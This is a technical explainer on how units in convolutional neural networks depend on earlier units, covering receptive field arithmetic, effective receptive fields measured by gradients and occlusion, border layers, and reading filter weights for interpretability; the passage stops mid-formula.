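# Tracing which earlier units a feature depends on in convolutional networks

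## Units, layers and the region a unit can see

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, common in image recognition, that passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer turns one grid of numbers into another, calculating every new number from a small patch of the old grid with weights set by training. In a network trained to classify photographs, numbers in the first layer often respond to oriented edges and colour contrasts, while numbers in deeper layers tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters. Nobody specifies these patterns by hand, so to find out how a network builds an eye detector, a researcher has to work out which earlier numbers the detector depends on, and how strongly.

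The design borrows from neurophysiology. In experiments on cats and monkeys, published from 1959 on, Hubel and Wiesel found that neurons in the early visual cortex respond to edges and bars within a limited patch of the visual field, called the neuron's receptive field. Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980 arranged artificial detectors of this kind in layers, and in 1989 LeCun and collaborators trained such a network from end to end to read handwritten ZIP codes. In the Stanford lecture slides *Image Classification with CNNs*, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) write that convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020 and that transformers, a different architecture, have led since 2021. The chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* in the open textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* still describes convolutional networks as a cornerstone of the field, alongside vision transformers.

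### What one layer computes

The output of a layer has a height, a width and a depth. A unit is one number in that output, at one position in one channel. A channel is all the units in a layer that apply the same learned filter, each at a different position. A feature is the pattern in an image that a channel, or a direction across several channels, responds to.

The filter is a small block of weights. To compute one unit, the layer places the filter over a window of the layer below, multiplies each weight by the value under it, adds up the products, and adds one further learned number, the bias. For output channel o at row i and column j:

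z(o, i, j) = b(o) + Σ w(o, c, u, v) · x(c, s·i + u − p, s·j + v − p)

Here x is the output of the layer below, w the filter and b the bias. The sum runs over every channel c of the layer below and over the filter's rows u and columns v, each from 0 to k − 1, where k is the filter's width, or kernel size. The stride s is the number of positions the window moves between neighbouring units. The padding p is the number of rows and columns of zeros that the layer adds around the edge of its input. Most layers then apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a = max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero.

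Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* gives an example with two input channels and a 2×2 filter. In the first channel, the window holds 0, 1, 3 and 4 and the weights are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the products add up to 19. In the second, the window holds 1, 2, 4 and 5 and the weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives 37. With no bias, the unit's value is 19 + 37 = 56. The unit combines eight inputs into one number, so you can't tell from the 56 alone that the second channel supplied about two thirds of it.

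A channel applies the same filter everywhere, so two of its units have the same connections with the same weights, shifted across the image, and differ only in the input values they receive. This reuse lets a few weights produce many units. Li and colleagues give the example of ten 5×5 filters applied to a 32×32 colour image with padding 2. Each filter has 5·5·3 = 75 weights and a bias, so the layer has 760 parameters, which produce 10,240 units.

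Pooling layers shrink the grid without any learned weights. Max pooling with a 2×2 window and stride 2 takes the largest of the four values in each window, separately for each channel. In the example from Li and colleagues, the rows 1 1 2 4, 5 6 7 8, 3 2 1 0 and 1 2 3 4 become the rows 6 8 and 3 4. Each pooled unit is connected to four units but takes its value from one of them, which can change from image to image.

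Many later networks also contain skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the next few layers and add it to their output. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) defined the block as y = F(x) + x, where F stands for two or three convolutions, and introduced it to make very deep networks trainable. Without skip connections, their 34-layer network had a higher error on ImageNet photographs than their 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%). Adding skip connections lowered the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%. Because of the addition, a unit after the block depends directly on the unit at the same position and in the same channel before it. Where the grid shrinks or the number of channels grows, the skip connection can apply a 1×1 convolution with stride 2 instead of copying the input.

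### The theoretical receptive field

The region that can affect a single unit widens as several such layers are stacked. A unit's theoretical receptive field is the set of positions in an earlier layer, or in the image, that are connected to the unit and so could affect it. The field depends on which earlier layer is meant, so that layer must be specified. Li and colleagues warn students against confusing the field in the input with the field in the previous layer. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* gives the smallest case where the two differ, in which two 2×2 convolutions are applied in sequence to a 3×3 input. The final unit has a field of four positions in the middle map and nine in the input.

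*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives the general calculation. It treats height and width separately, so we describe it for one dimension. We number the maps from 0 (the image) to L (the map containing the unit under study, which we call the target), and let r(l) be the width of the target's receptive field in map l. The target covers only itself in its own map, so r(L) = 1.

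Suppose the field in map l is r(l) neighbouring units wide. Their windows in the map below start s apart, so the last window starts s·(r(l) − 1) positions after the first, and it is k wide. The whole region is then s·(r(l) − 1) + k, or

r(l−1) = s(l)·r(l) + (k(l) − s(l))

where k(l) and s(l) are the kernel size and stride of layer l. Subtracting 1 from both sides turns this into r(l−1) − 1 = s(l)·(r(l) − 1) + (k(l) − 1). Applying that again and again, from the target down to the image, gives the closed form:

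r(0) = 1 + Σ (k(l) − 1) · s(1)·s(2)···s(l−1), summed over l = 1 to L

Each layer widens the receptive field in the input by its kernel size minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers below it. A layer with a 1×1 kernel adds nothing. For the field in map m instead of the input, the sum starts at layer m + 1 and leaves out the strides of layer m and the layers below it.

For example, a network might apply a 3×3 convolution with stride 1, then 2×2 pooling with stride 2, then another 3×3 convolution with stride 1. A unit in the last map has a field 3 wide in the pooled map. The field is 2·3 + (2 − 2) = 6 wide in the first convolution's output and 1·6 + (3 − 1) = 8 wide in the image. The closed form gives the same width in the image, 1 + 2·1 + 1·1 + 2·2 = 8.

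Textbooks and code often run the calculation upward instead, and ask how much of the image one unit of each successive map covers. The two directions meet at 8 but pass through different numbers on the way:

| Map | Width of the last unit's field in this map | Width in the image of the field of one unit of this map |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 8 | 1 |
| After the first convolution | 6 | 3 |
| After pooling | 3 | 4 |
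| After the second convolution | 1 | 8 |

*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, uses the upward form on a network named Impala and gets field sizes of 3, 5, 9 and 13 pixels for the first four layers. Le and Borji (2017) compare the two procedures in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*. The upward one gives the image field of every layer in a single pass. The downward one must be rerun for each target layer, but it gives the target's field in every map in between, which is needed when searching for earlier units. Le and Borji use "effective receptive field" for the whole region of the image that could affect a unit, but the term now usually means the smaller part of that region whose influence is not negligible.

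They also define the reverse notion, the projective field, which is the set of units in the next layer that one unit feeds. With a 3×3 filter and stride 1, a unit away from the edges feeds nine positions in every output channel. With a 5×5 filter and stride 2, it feeds four to nine positions, depending on where it lies. Neighboring units in the same channel can therefore have different numbers of dependents because of the stride.

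The same reasoning gives the field's location. If the target's field in map l runs from position u to position v, counting from 0, then in the map below it runs from s·u − p to s·v − p + k − 1. If both convolutions in the example have padding p = 1, the unit at position 5 of the last map covers the eight pixels from 7 to 14. The unit at position 0 nominally covers −3 to 4, but three of those positions lie outside the image, so only five pixels can affect it. Units at the border therefore depend on fewer pixels than units in the middle, although their filters are identical.

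A dilated convolution spreads the weights of a filter of size k apart by a factor α, so the receptive field formula treats it as a filter of size α(k − 1) + 1. Batch normalisation, a common rescaling step, does not change the receptive field in a trained network. During training, however, it uses statistics from the whole layer, so every unit depends on the whole image.

Published figures provide a check on the arithmetic. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) lists widths for VGG, a plain stack of 3×3 convolutions and pooling layers, that begin 3, 5, 6, 10 and end at 212 pixels. Araujo and colleagues also report 212 for VGG-16. For the older AlexNet, the two sources give different widths, 167 and 195 pixels. The formula gives 167 with pooling windows 2 wide and 195 with windows 3 wide, because the extra position in each of the three pooling layers adds a total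 of 4 + 8 + 16 = 28 pixels.

### Branches and skip connections

A path is a chain of connected units, one per layer. With a skip connection, more than one path leads from an early unit to a later one. Each path has its own field, given by the same formula, and the later unit's field is the union of these fields. Araujo and colleagues show that this union is the largest of these fields when the network is aligned, meaning that all paths have the same total stride and their fields share the same centre.

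Otherwise, a layer may have no single receptive field size, as their toy example shows. The network adds the results of two branches. One is a single convolution 5 wide with stride 2, and the other is two successive convolutions, each 3 wide with stride 1. Both branches span five samples, but the first advances by two samples per unit and the second by one. As a result, the second output unit draws on six samples and the third on five.

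An identity skip connection cannot enlarge the field, since a plain copy has a kernel size of 1. *Size Matters* (2021) therefore ignores such connections and treats the field as an upper bound on the area that a position can combine. But the shorter paths matter for tracing dependence, and *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) gives each layer both a smallest and a largest field. Three residual blocks of two 3×3 convolutions each offer eight routes, if a route either takes or skips each whole block, with widths of 1, 5, 9 or 13. The outermost positions of the 13-wide field can reach the target only through all six convolutions, while the central position also has a direct copy. A skip connection that carries a 1×1 convolution with stride 2 reads only one position in four, so the remaining positions can contribute only through the other branch.

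### What the field leaves open

In the later layers of large networks, the theoretical field excludes almost none of the image. Araujo and colleagues computed fields 483 pixels wide for ResNet-50, 1,027 for ResNet-101 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2, and He and colleagues trained their ResNets on crops 224 pixels wide. In shallower networks, the field can limit which pixels affect a unit. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), on medical image reconstruction, gives fields of 49, 143 and 331 pixels for networks of depth 1, 2 and 3, but every pixel in its images could affect every other only if the field was wider than 640 pixels.

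Even a small field contains many units, because a convolution normally sums over every channel in its window. If the two lower maps in the worked example have 64 channels each, the last unit is connected to 3·3·64 = 576 units in the pooled map, 6·6·64 = 2,304 units in the map before it, and 8·8·3 = 192 numbers in the image. Some architectures limit these connections by dividing the channels into groups that do not mix within a layer. Without such groups, every unit at the same position in the same layer has the same field, whether its channel responds to fur or to wheels. The field shows which positions can affect a unit, but not which patterns at those positions the unit uses.

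### Four senses of dependence

One unit can "depend on" another in several senses, which a small example helps distinguish. Suppose a target unit has no bias and takes input from three earlier units, with values 3, 0 and 4 and weights 2, 5 and −2. The weighted sum is 6 + 0 − 8 = −2, which the ReLU turns into 0.

The target *is connected to* an earlier unit if at least one path runs between them, regardless of the image. Here it is connected to all three. The target *is sensitive to* an earlier unit on a given image if a small change in that unit's value changes the target's value. Here it is sensitive to none of them, because the sum stays below zero. The target *received a contribution from* an earlier unit if a method for dividing up the target's value on that image assigns the unit a share. If the method multiplies weight by value in the sum before the ReLU, the shares are 6, 0 and −8.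 The target *would change without* an earlier unit if replacing that unit's value with a baseline such as zero, called ablation, changes the target's value. Here that is true only of the third unit, whose ablation raises the target from 0 to 6.

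## How much of the receptive field has real influence

A unit is connected to every position in its theoretical receptive field, but some of those connections carry almost no influence. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) introduced the effective receptive field, the part that has real influence on the unit, and found that in deep networks it is often a small patch in the middle. The main reason is that a central pixel can reach the unit along many paths, while a corner pixel may have only one.

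### Measuring influence with gradients

Luo and colleagues measure influence by the partial derivative ∂y/∂x, which is the change in the target unit y per small change in the pixel x. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives this derivative for every pixel in one pass. They set the gradient to 1 at the centre unit of the output map and to 0 at all the others, then run the procedure down to the image. At each layer, a lower unit's gradient is the sum of the gradients of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. A ReLU whose input is negative passes nothing back. The pass can also stop at an earlier layer, where it shows which positions in that layer matter to the target. (Splitting the result by channel is a matter for credit propagation, treated later.)

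The result depends on the image, because different images switch on different ReLUs. If the target's own ReLU is off, every derivative is zero. Luo and colleagues therefore average over many inputs and, for untrained networks, over many random sets of weights.

Positive and negative derivatives can cancel in such an average. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) sets negative values to zero on each image before averaging, and *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) uses absolute values.

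### Why the influence is bell-shaped

The simplest case is a stack of n convolutions with one channel each, stride 1, no ReLU and k×k filters whose weights all equal one. Each filter is the product of a row of ones and a column of ones, so it is enough to work in one dimension. Each step down the network convolves the gradient with k ones. With k = 2, the gradient starts as 1 and becomes 1 1, then 1 2 1, then 1 3 3 1, which are the binomial coefficients. With k = 3, it becomes 1 1 1, then 1 2 3 2 1, then 1 3 6 7 6 3 1. Each value is the number of paths from one pixel to the target.

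After six layers with k = 3, the thirteen input positions have 1, 6, 21, 50, 90, 126, 141, 126, 90, 50, 21, 6 and 1 paths to the target. The middle five positions account for 573 of the 3⁶ = 729 paths, or 79%. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the centre pixel has 141² = 19,881 paths to the target and a corner pixel has one.

The bell shape follows from the central limit theorem. Divided by their total, the path counts become probabilities. Each is the chance that n independent steps, drawn evenly from 0 to k − 1, add up to a given position. The sum of many such steps is roughly Gaussian. One step has variance (k² − 1)/12, and variances of independent steps add, so the standard deviation, or spread, of the influence is

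σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12)

For n layers of 3×3 filters, the spread of influence is √(2n/3). Six layers give a spread of 2 in a field 13 wide, and 24 layers give a spread of 4 in a field 49 wide. Positions within two spreads of the centre make up 9 of the 13 in the shallower network and 17 of the 49 in the deeper one. The spread grows as √n and the theoretical field as n, so the influential fraction of the width shrinks as 1/√n.

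Kernel size k affects the spread of influence more than depth does, because the spread is nearly proportional to k. Fifteen layers of 3×3 filters and a single 31×31 filter both have a receptive field 31 units wide, but the spread is √10 ≈ 3.2 for the stack and √80 ≈ 8.9 for the single filter.

The concentration at the centre comes from overlapping windows. If the stride equals the filter size, windows do not overlap and every pixel has exactly one path to the target. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) analyse this case in *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*. With uniform filters of width F, the effective field after n layers is Fⁿ wide, the same as the theoretical one. Most networks use stride 1 in most layers and a larger stride in a few. Luo and colleagues replaced three layers of a 15-layer network with stride-2 convolutions, and in another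 version with dilated convolutions of factors 2, 4 and 8. Both changes widened the effective field considerably. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* reports that in a trained ResNet-50, measured over 5,000 photographs, the ratio between effective field sizes closely matches the stride of 2.

### What the derivation assumes

The weights in a real filter vary, but the argument still works if they are all positive, with the weights as the probabilities of the steps. It requires every layer to use the same weights, and it describes the overall shape for large n, though individual pixels can deviate from that shape.

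Untrained networks have random weights with zero mean, so the expected gradient at every pixel is zero. But the variance of the gradient follows the same recursion as the gradient in the all-ones network, up to a constant factor, so it has the same bell shape. The typical size of the gradient is the square root of the variance, which gives a bell √2 times as wide. The bell shape only requires the layers to have the same weight variance, up to a constant.

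ReLUs require further assumptions because each one multiplies the gradient passing through it by 1 or 0. Luo and colleagues assume that these factors are independent of the weights and of the gradients from the layers above, and that the ReLUs' inputs are symmetric around zero. Under these assumptions, the ReLUs rescale the variance without changing its shape. But the weights help determine which ReLUs are on, so the independence is only approximate. Training weakens the argument further by giving each layer its own structured filters, with negative weights that let one path cancel another. Luo and colleagues leave the analysis of negative weights to future work.

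Skip connections narrow the effective field. A network of D residual blocks has 2^D routes through it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Supplementary Material for Understanding the Effective Receptive Field*, treat the influence as a sum of Gaussians, one for each route. The most common routes pass through about half the blocks, so their spread is about 1/√2 that of the longest route. Of the eight routes through the three-block network described earlier, one has no convolutions, three have two, three have four and one has six. If all eight carry equal weight, the average route has three convolutions. With uniform filters, the spread is then √(2·3/3) ≈ 1.4, compared with 2 for a plain stack of six layers with the same theoretical field.

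### Untrained and trained networks

Luo and colleagues checked the growth rates on untrained networks with 3×3 filters. They counted a pixel as part of the effective field if its value was above 4.55% of the value at the centre, and took the square root of the number of such pixels as the field's size. On logarithmic axes, the effective size grew with depth at a slope of 0.56 (predicted 0.5), and the ratio of effective to theoretical size fell at a slope of −0.43 (predicted −0.5). They describe their cut-off as two standard deviations, but a Gaussian falls to 4.55% of its peak at about 2.5 standard deviations. This difference changes the sizes by a constant factor, so it doesn't affect the slopes.

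They also measured two ResNets before and after training. The first, with 17 residual blocks and no downsampling, classified 32×32 CIFAR-10 photographs with 89% accuracy. Its theoretical field was 74×74 pixels, more than twice as wide as the images. Training enlarged the effective field significantly, but it still did not fill the image. The second network labelled the pixels of street scenes from the CamVid dataset and had a theoretical field of 505×505 pixels. During training, its effective field grew from about 100 to about 150 pixels in diameter, or from roughly 3% to 7% of the theoretical field's area.

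Luo and colleagues suggested that standard initial weights make the effective receptive field too small at the start of training. In theory, influence spreads furthest when the weight is placed at the corners of the filter. In one dimension with k = 3, weights of ½, 0 and ½ give a variance of 1 per layer, compared with 2/3 for equal weights. Luo and colleagues tried a milder version, with larger initial weights towards the edge of each filter. In a few cases a CIFAR-10 network trained 30% faster, but the benefit was not always significant.

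Researchers have not settled why training enlarges the effective field. In *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, Frija-Altarac and Toews (2025) propose that antisymmetric filters are responsible. When followed by a ReLU, the filter [1, 1] spreads a single bright pixel over two positions, while [−1, 1] moves it to one side without spreading it. Repeated shifts in one direction carry information at the maximum speed, while n rounds of spreading cover a distance proportional only to √n. The mechanism is plausible, and the paper's examples demonstrate it in single filters. Frija-Altarac and Toews also write that Luo and colleagues saw the effective field typically grow to match the theoretical one. But the CamVid network's effective field reached less than a third of the theoretical width.

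Training can also bring filters closer to uniform. Tomasini and colleagues compared the filters of an 11-layer VGG network before and after training. Filters became smoother across their width in layers 2 to 6 on CIFAR-10, and in every layer except the first on ImageNet. They found nearly uniform filters only in an artificial task, where the network had to judge whether two lit pixels were closer together than a set distance. In that task, the √n model correctly predicted how sensitivity to noise and to small shifts changed through much of the network.

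The Gaussian model fits large trained classifiers less well. Kim and colleagues took ResNets trained on ImageNet, averaged the channels at the centre of the last 7×7 map, and fitted a Gaussian to the resulting field.

| Network | Theoretical field (pixels) | Fitted spread, horizontal and vertical (pixels) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 435 | 77 and 74 | 69.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 96 and 97 | 73.3% |
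| ResNet-50 | 427 | 65 and 62 | 76.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 60 and 61 | 77.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 61 and 59 | 78.3% |

From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, the theoretical field more than triples, but the spread stays near 60 pixels. (The theoretical widths differ from those Araujo and colleagues computed because the implementations differ.) Kim and colleagues interpret this as saturation rather than growth with the square root of depth. But the images were only 224 pixels wide, so a region extending two spreads on either side of the centre is wider than the image. The image edges could explain part of the levelling off, although ResNet-34 had a larger fitted spread, so higher values were possible. Accuracy did not follow either measure of field size.

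The fitted bell curves also hid a checkerboard of strong and weak pixels. When a window 3 wide moves in steps of 2, it covers positions 0 to 2, then 2 to 4, then 4 to 6, so each interior even position is covered twice and each odd position only once. This difference accumulates over several layers, so neighbouring pixels can have very different influence. Kim and colleagues removed the pattern by extending the filters to even widths and retraining the networks. Accuracy on ordinary object photographs fell slightly, but the networks became better at detecting small perturbations.

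### Covering parts of the image

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) had earlier estimated the size of the receptive field by making large changes to the image, in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They studied two AlexNet networks, one trained to recognise objects in ImageNet and the other to recognise scenes in the Places dataset.

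For each unit, they chose the images that activated it most strongly from a set of 200,000. They made about 5,000 copies of each chosen image, each with an 11×11 patch of random content at a different position on a grid with 3-pixel steps. They ran the copies through the network and mapped how much the patch at each position changed the unit's value from its value on the original image. The strongest response occurs at a different place in each image, so they centred each map on that place before averaging the maps.

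| Layer | Theoretical width (pixels) | Measured width, Places network | Measured width, ImageNet network | Measured share of theoretical width, Places network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling 1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 | 94% |
| Pooling 2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 | 56% |
| Convolution 3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 | 53% |
| Convolution 4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 | 46% |
| Pooling 5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 | 37% |

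The measured field grows with depth but covers a shrinking share of the theoretical field, as the path-counting argument predicts. The widths are almost the same in the two networks even though they were trained on different images, which suggests that the architecture affected the average size more than the training set did.

Unlike the gradient, occlusion shows whether the unit's value would change if part of the image were replaced, so it can detect an effect where a ReLU makes the derivative zero. Each patch covers 121 pixels, which limits the resolution, and can introduce edges that were not in the photograph. The results also depend on the choice of images. Maps made from the strongest activations show which regions activate a unit when its preferred pattern is present, but they may miss regions that usually suppress it.

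### Layers whose field exceeds the image

Once a unit's field covers the whole image, a further convolution cannot bring in new pixels. Richter and colleagues tested whether such layers still improve a classifier in *Should You Go Deeper?* They define the border layer as the first layer whose input has a theoretical field larger than the image. In VGG-16, a unit's field is 32 pixels wide after the sixth convolution, 40 after the seventh and 44 after the pooling that follows, so the eighth convolution is the border layer for a 32-pixel image.

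They located the useful layers with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the image's label from the outputs of one layer. They also computed each layer's saturation, the fraction of directions in its output space needed to explain 99% of the variance. In four VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, probe accuracy rose up to the border layer and then stopped improving, while saturation fell. They saw the same pattern on a second dataset of 32-pixel images, in a VGG with dilated filters and in a ResNet-18 without its skip connections. They call the layers after the border unproductive.

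The size of the object mattered more than the size of the input. In *Size Matters*, Richter and colleagues placed CIFAR-10 images at random positions on a black canvas 160 pixels wide, and probe performance levelled off much as it had with the original 32-pixel images. When they instead enlarged the images to 160 pixels, the improvement was distributed very differently among the layers. Images that were too large caused the opposite problem. At 1,024 pixels, the first half of a ResNet-18 did little to improve probe performance, and the network's accuracy was 86.77%, compared with 92.79% at 224 pixels.

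When a separate probe was trained at each position of VGG-16's maps, the central positions in early layers predicted the label best and the corners worst. Beyond the border layer, the positions became more alike, as more of them received information from the whole image. Units in these later layers still depend on earlier units, but much of what they do is pass on or spread information the network has already extracted.

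Skip connections move the border deeper, because they carry values with small fields past the convolutions that would have enlarged those fields. *Should You Go Deeper?* tested this first on networks with parallel branches of 3×3 and 7×7 filters. Probe results stopped improving at the layer where the smallest field exceeded the image, while the layer where the largest field did so had no visible effect on them. The smallest field also predicted where ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 stopped improving. On CIFAR-10 at the original image size, ResNet-18 reached 84.61% accuracy with its skip connections and 79.05% without them.

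As a practical test, Richter and colleagues replaced the border layer and everything after it with a simple classifier and retrained each network ten times. Average accuracy rose for every architecture they tried. Removing the first two downsampling layers, which makes every field about four times narrower, also helped. This raised ResNet-34's accuracy from 82.76% to 92.21% but required more computation.

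*Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* (Richter and Pal, 2022) extended the idea to ImageNet. Richter and Pal calculated that EfficientNet-B0 needs images at least 299 pixels wide to make full use of its layers, but it normally receives 224-pixel images. Reducing the downsampling raised its accuracy from 77.1% to 78.5%, but also raised the operations per image from 0.42 to 1.78 billion. The extra computation could explain part of the gain. Some other effect of higher resolution could too, because the same change raised EfficientNet-B4's accuracy from 82.9% to 83.3%, even though that model's 380-pixel images were already large enough by the same criterion.

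The border rule is also hard to derive from influence. It uses the theoretical field, but Luo and colleagues found that in a trained network with a theoretical field of 74 pixels, the effective field did not fill a 32-pixel image. A unit at the border may therefore barely respond to some of the pixels it is connected to. Richter and Pal themselves call the rule an oversimplification. The evidence for it comes from the probes and the retraining experiments, and is strongest for small images.

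### Fields that depend on the task

More recent measurements show that the data can limit the effective field to well below the size the architecture allows. Lan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution*, trained convolutional networks to predict how the crystal grains in a metal change over time. One network had a theoretical field 35 pixels wide, but its effective field averaged 12.3 pixels in diameter, or 9.7% of the theoretical area. The effective field was compact and nearly identical from place to place for targets inside a grain, long and narrow for targets along a boundary, and broader for targets where several grains met.

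They then trained networks of increasing depth to predict 10, 100 or 1,000 simulation steps ahead. For each interval, the effective field grew with the theoretical one and then approached a limit. The limit was higher for longer intervals, over which changes travel further. Prediction error fell steeply until the effective field approached its limit, and more slowly afterwards. In a network that also received the temperature at each point, the effective field was wider where the metal was hotter and its boundaries moved faster. A single trained network can therefore use different amounts of context at different positions in the same input.

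Dos Santos Silva and Comin (2026), in *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation*, found a similar limit in networks that outline blood vessels. They varied the theoretical field and tested on microscope images of mouse cortex and photographs of the human retina. The effective field settled at about 20 pixels. Wider context helped modestly with the retinal photographs, which have a fixed overall layout with an optic disc and a visible border.

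These sizes are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the definitions differ. Lan and colleagues include every pixel whose gradient exceeds 1% of the maximum and report the diameter of a circle with the same area as those pixels. For a Gaussian with a spread of 10 pixels, their method gives about 61 pixels and the method of Luo and colleagues gives about 44. Kim and colleagues would report the fitted spread, which is 10.

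*Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) separates the effects of architecture and training in models that infer a function from scattered observations. It measures the share of a prediction's sensitivity that falls within a fixed distance of the predicted point. Before training, this share was nearly the same for different input distributions, so the architecture determined it. After training, some models adapted their range to the task. One model, SConvCNP, stayed local even though its design connects every point to every other.

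The amount of training data may also affect the size of the effective field. *Dual-Kernel Adapter* (2026) reports that the effective fields of adapters, small modules added to a pretrained network, shrank as the training set got smaller. Those experiments used transformers, so they are only indirect evidence about convolutional networks.

Some networks learn the size of their theoretical receptive fields during training. *Adaptive receptive field-based spatial-frequency feature reconstruction network for fine-grained few-shot image classification* (2026) describes one. In one branch of a small version, the two adjustable layers ended with sizes of 3×5 and 7×3 on photographs of birds, 5×5 and 3×5 on dogs, and 5×3 and 5×5 on cars. These sizes show which positions each layer can take input from, but they don't measure how much influence each position has.

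Large filters are designed to widen the effective field, but they can also change its shape. *UniConvNet* (Wang and Xi, 2025) compared a ResNet-101 with two large-kernel networks, SLaK and UniRepLKNet. The ResNet had a small, roughly Gaussian field. The large-kernel networks had much wider fields, in which influence either peaked at unexpected positions or stayed similar across distances from the centre. The Gaussian shape is therefore a property of stacks of many small filters, and the most influential units in a large-kernel network may not be the central ones.

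Wang and Xi combined filters of widths 7, 9 and 11 to obtain a wide receptive field in which influence still declines smoothly from the centre. Their smaller model reached 84.2% on ImageNet, compared with 82.5% for SLaK and 83.2% for UniRepLKNet at a similar size. They attribute the result mainly to the field's width and shape. But the model also builds on InternImage, which scored 83.5%, and adds other new operations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the field.

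## Reading dependencies from the weights

A filter's weights show which channels in the layer below can affect a unit at each position in its receptive field. All units in a channel share the same filter, so one reading of the weights applies across the whole map and to every image.

First-layer filters are easy to display as small colour pictures because they act on the red, green and blue values of the image. Deeper filters act on dozens or hundreds of channels, and researchers rarely looked at their individual weights until about 2020. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes how to display these weights. It is part of the Circuits project, which aimed to work out how InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, computes its features.

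### One grid for each pair of channels

The weights w(o, c, u, v) contain a small grid of numbers for each pair of output channel o and input channel c, so a target channel has one grid for each earlier channel. In a 5×5 grid, the middle weight of the top row multiplies the input value two positions above the centre.

If the earlier layer ends in a ReLU, its values are never negative, so a positive weight can only raise the target's sum (excitation) and a negative weight can only lower it (inhibition). In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) read grids of weights this way and found, for instance, a car detector that responds to windows at the top of its filter and wheels at the bottom.

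Nobody can study hundreds of grids for every target, so the next step is to rank the earlier channels by the size of their weights. The usual measure is the norm of the grid, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Other measures can give a different order, as three invented 3×3 grids show:

| Grid | Norm | Sum | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2 down the left column, 0 in the middle, −2 down the right | 4.9 | 0 | 2 |
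| B: 1 everywhere | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| C: 4 in the centre, 0 elsewhere | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Channel A ranks last by the sum because it has no net effect when its pattern fills the window evenly. It ranks first by the norm because the target responds strongly to which side of the window the pattern is on.

A grid of weights is hard to interpret without knowing what the two channels respond to. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah makes understanding the channels the first step and reading the weights the second. Voss and colleagues label each channel with a feature visualisation, a synthetic image optimised to activate it, and compare these images to variable names in a program. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) argues that the images can themselves be hard to interpret, so the method only moves the problem from the weights to the features.

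The objection is strongest for channels that respond to several unrelated things, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out that if a channel with five meanings feeds another with five, a single grid combines 25 connections that can't be considered separately. A feature may also correspond to a direction across several channels. If p(c) and q(o) are the coefficients of an earlier and a later direction, the grid between them is Σ q(o) · w(o, c, u, v) · p(c), summed over both sets of channels. This sum is simple to compute, but it requires finding the right directions first.

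*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) says that combining images and grids gives "strong visual intuition" for how simple features form complex ones. That intuition is useful, but a convincing diagram doesn't measure how much of the target's behaviour the displayed weights account for.

### Putting weights on a common scale

Ranking by raw weight size is flawed because the weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If all the weights and the bias leading into an earlier channel were multiplied by 10, and all the weights leading out of it were divided by 10, the network's output would stay the same. But the channel's grids would shrink to a tenth of their size and might drop out of the ranking.

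The standard remedy is to multiply each grid by the typical size of the earlier channel's values, such as their standard deviation over a sample of images. This makes the ranking independent of the arbitrary scale, but it requires a dataset, which the method otherwise doesn't need.

Batch normalisation needs a correction of its own. In a trained network, it turns the weighted sum z into γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β, where μ and σ² are a mean and variance saved from training, γ and β are learned numbers, and ε is a small constant. All of these are fixed, so they can be absorbed into the convolution before it:

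w′ = γ · w/√(σ² + ε)  and  b′ = γ · (b − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

With γ = −0.5, σ = 2 and a negligible ε, a weight of 3 becomes −0.75, so a connection that looks excitatory from the original weight is actually inhibitory. The correction multiplies all of one target's grids by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order by norm, but it matters when comparing different targets.

It also gives a rough scale for the earlier channel's values without running any images. If a ReLU directly follows the normalisation, the values before the ReLU had a mean of about β and a standard deviation of about |γ| on the training data.

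### Bottlenecks and pooling branches

Many of InceptionV1's filters do not act directly on the previous layer. A 1×1 convolution first compresses its channels into a much smaller number, the bottleneck, and a 3×3 or 5×5 convolution then acts on the result. Bottleneck channels often respond to a mixture of things because they hold so much compressed information. Voss and colleagues therefore skip them and multiply the two sets of weights together. If A(m, c) connects earlier channel c to bottleneck channel m, and B(o, m, u, v) connects m to the target, the combined weight is

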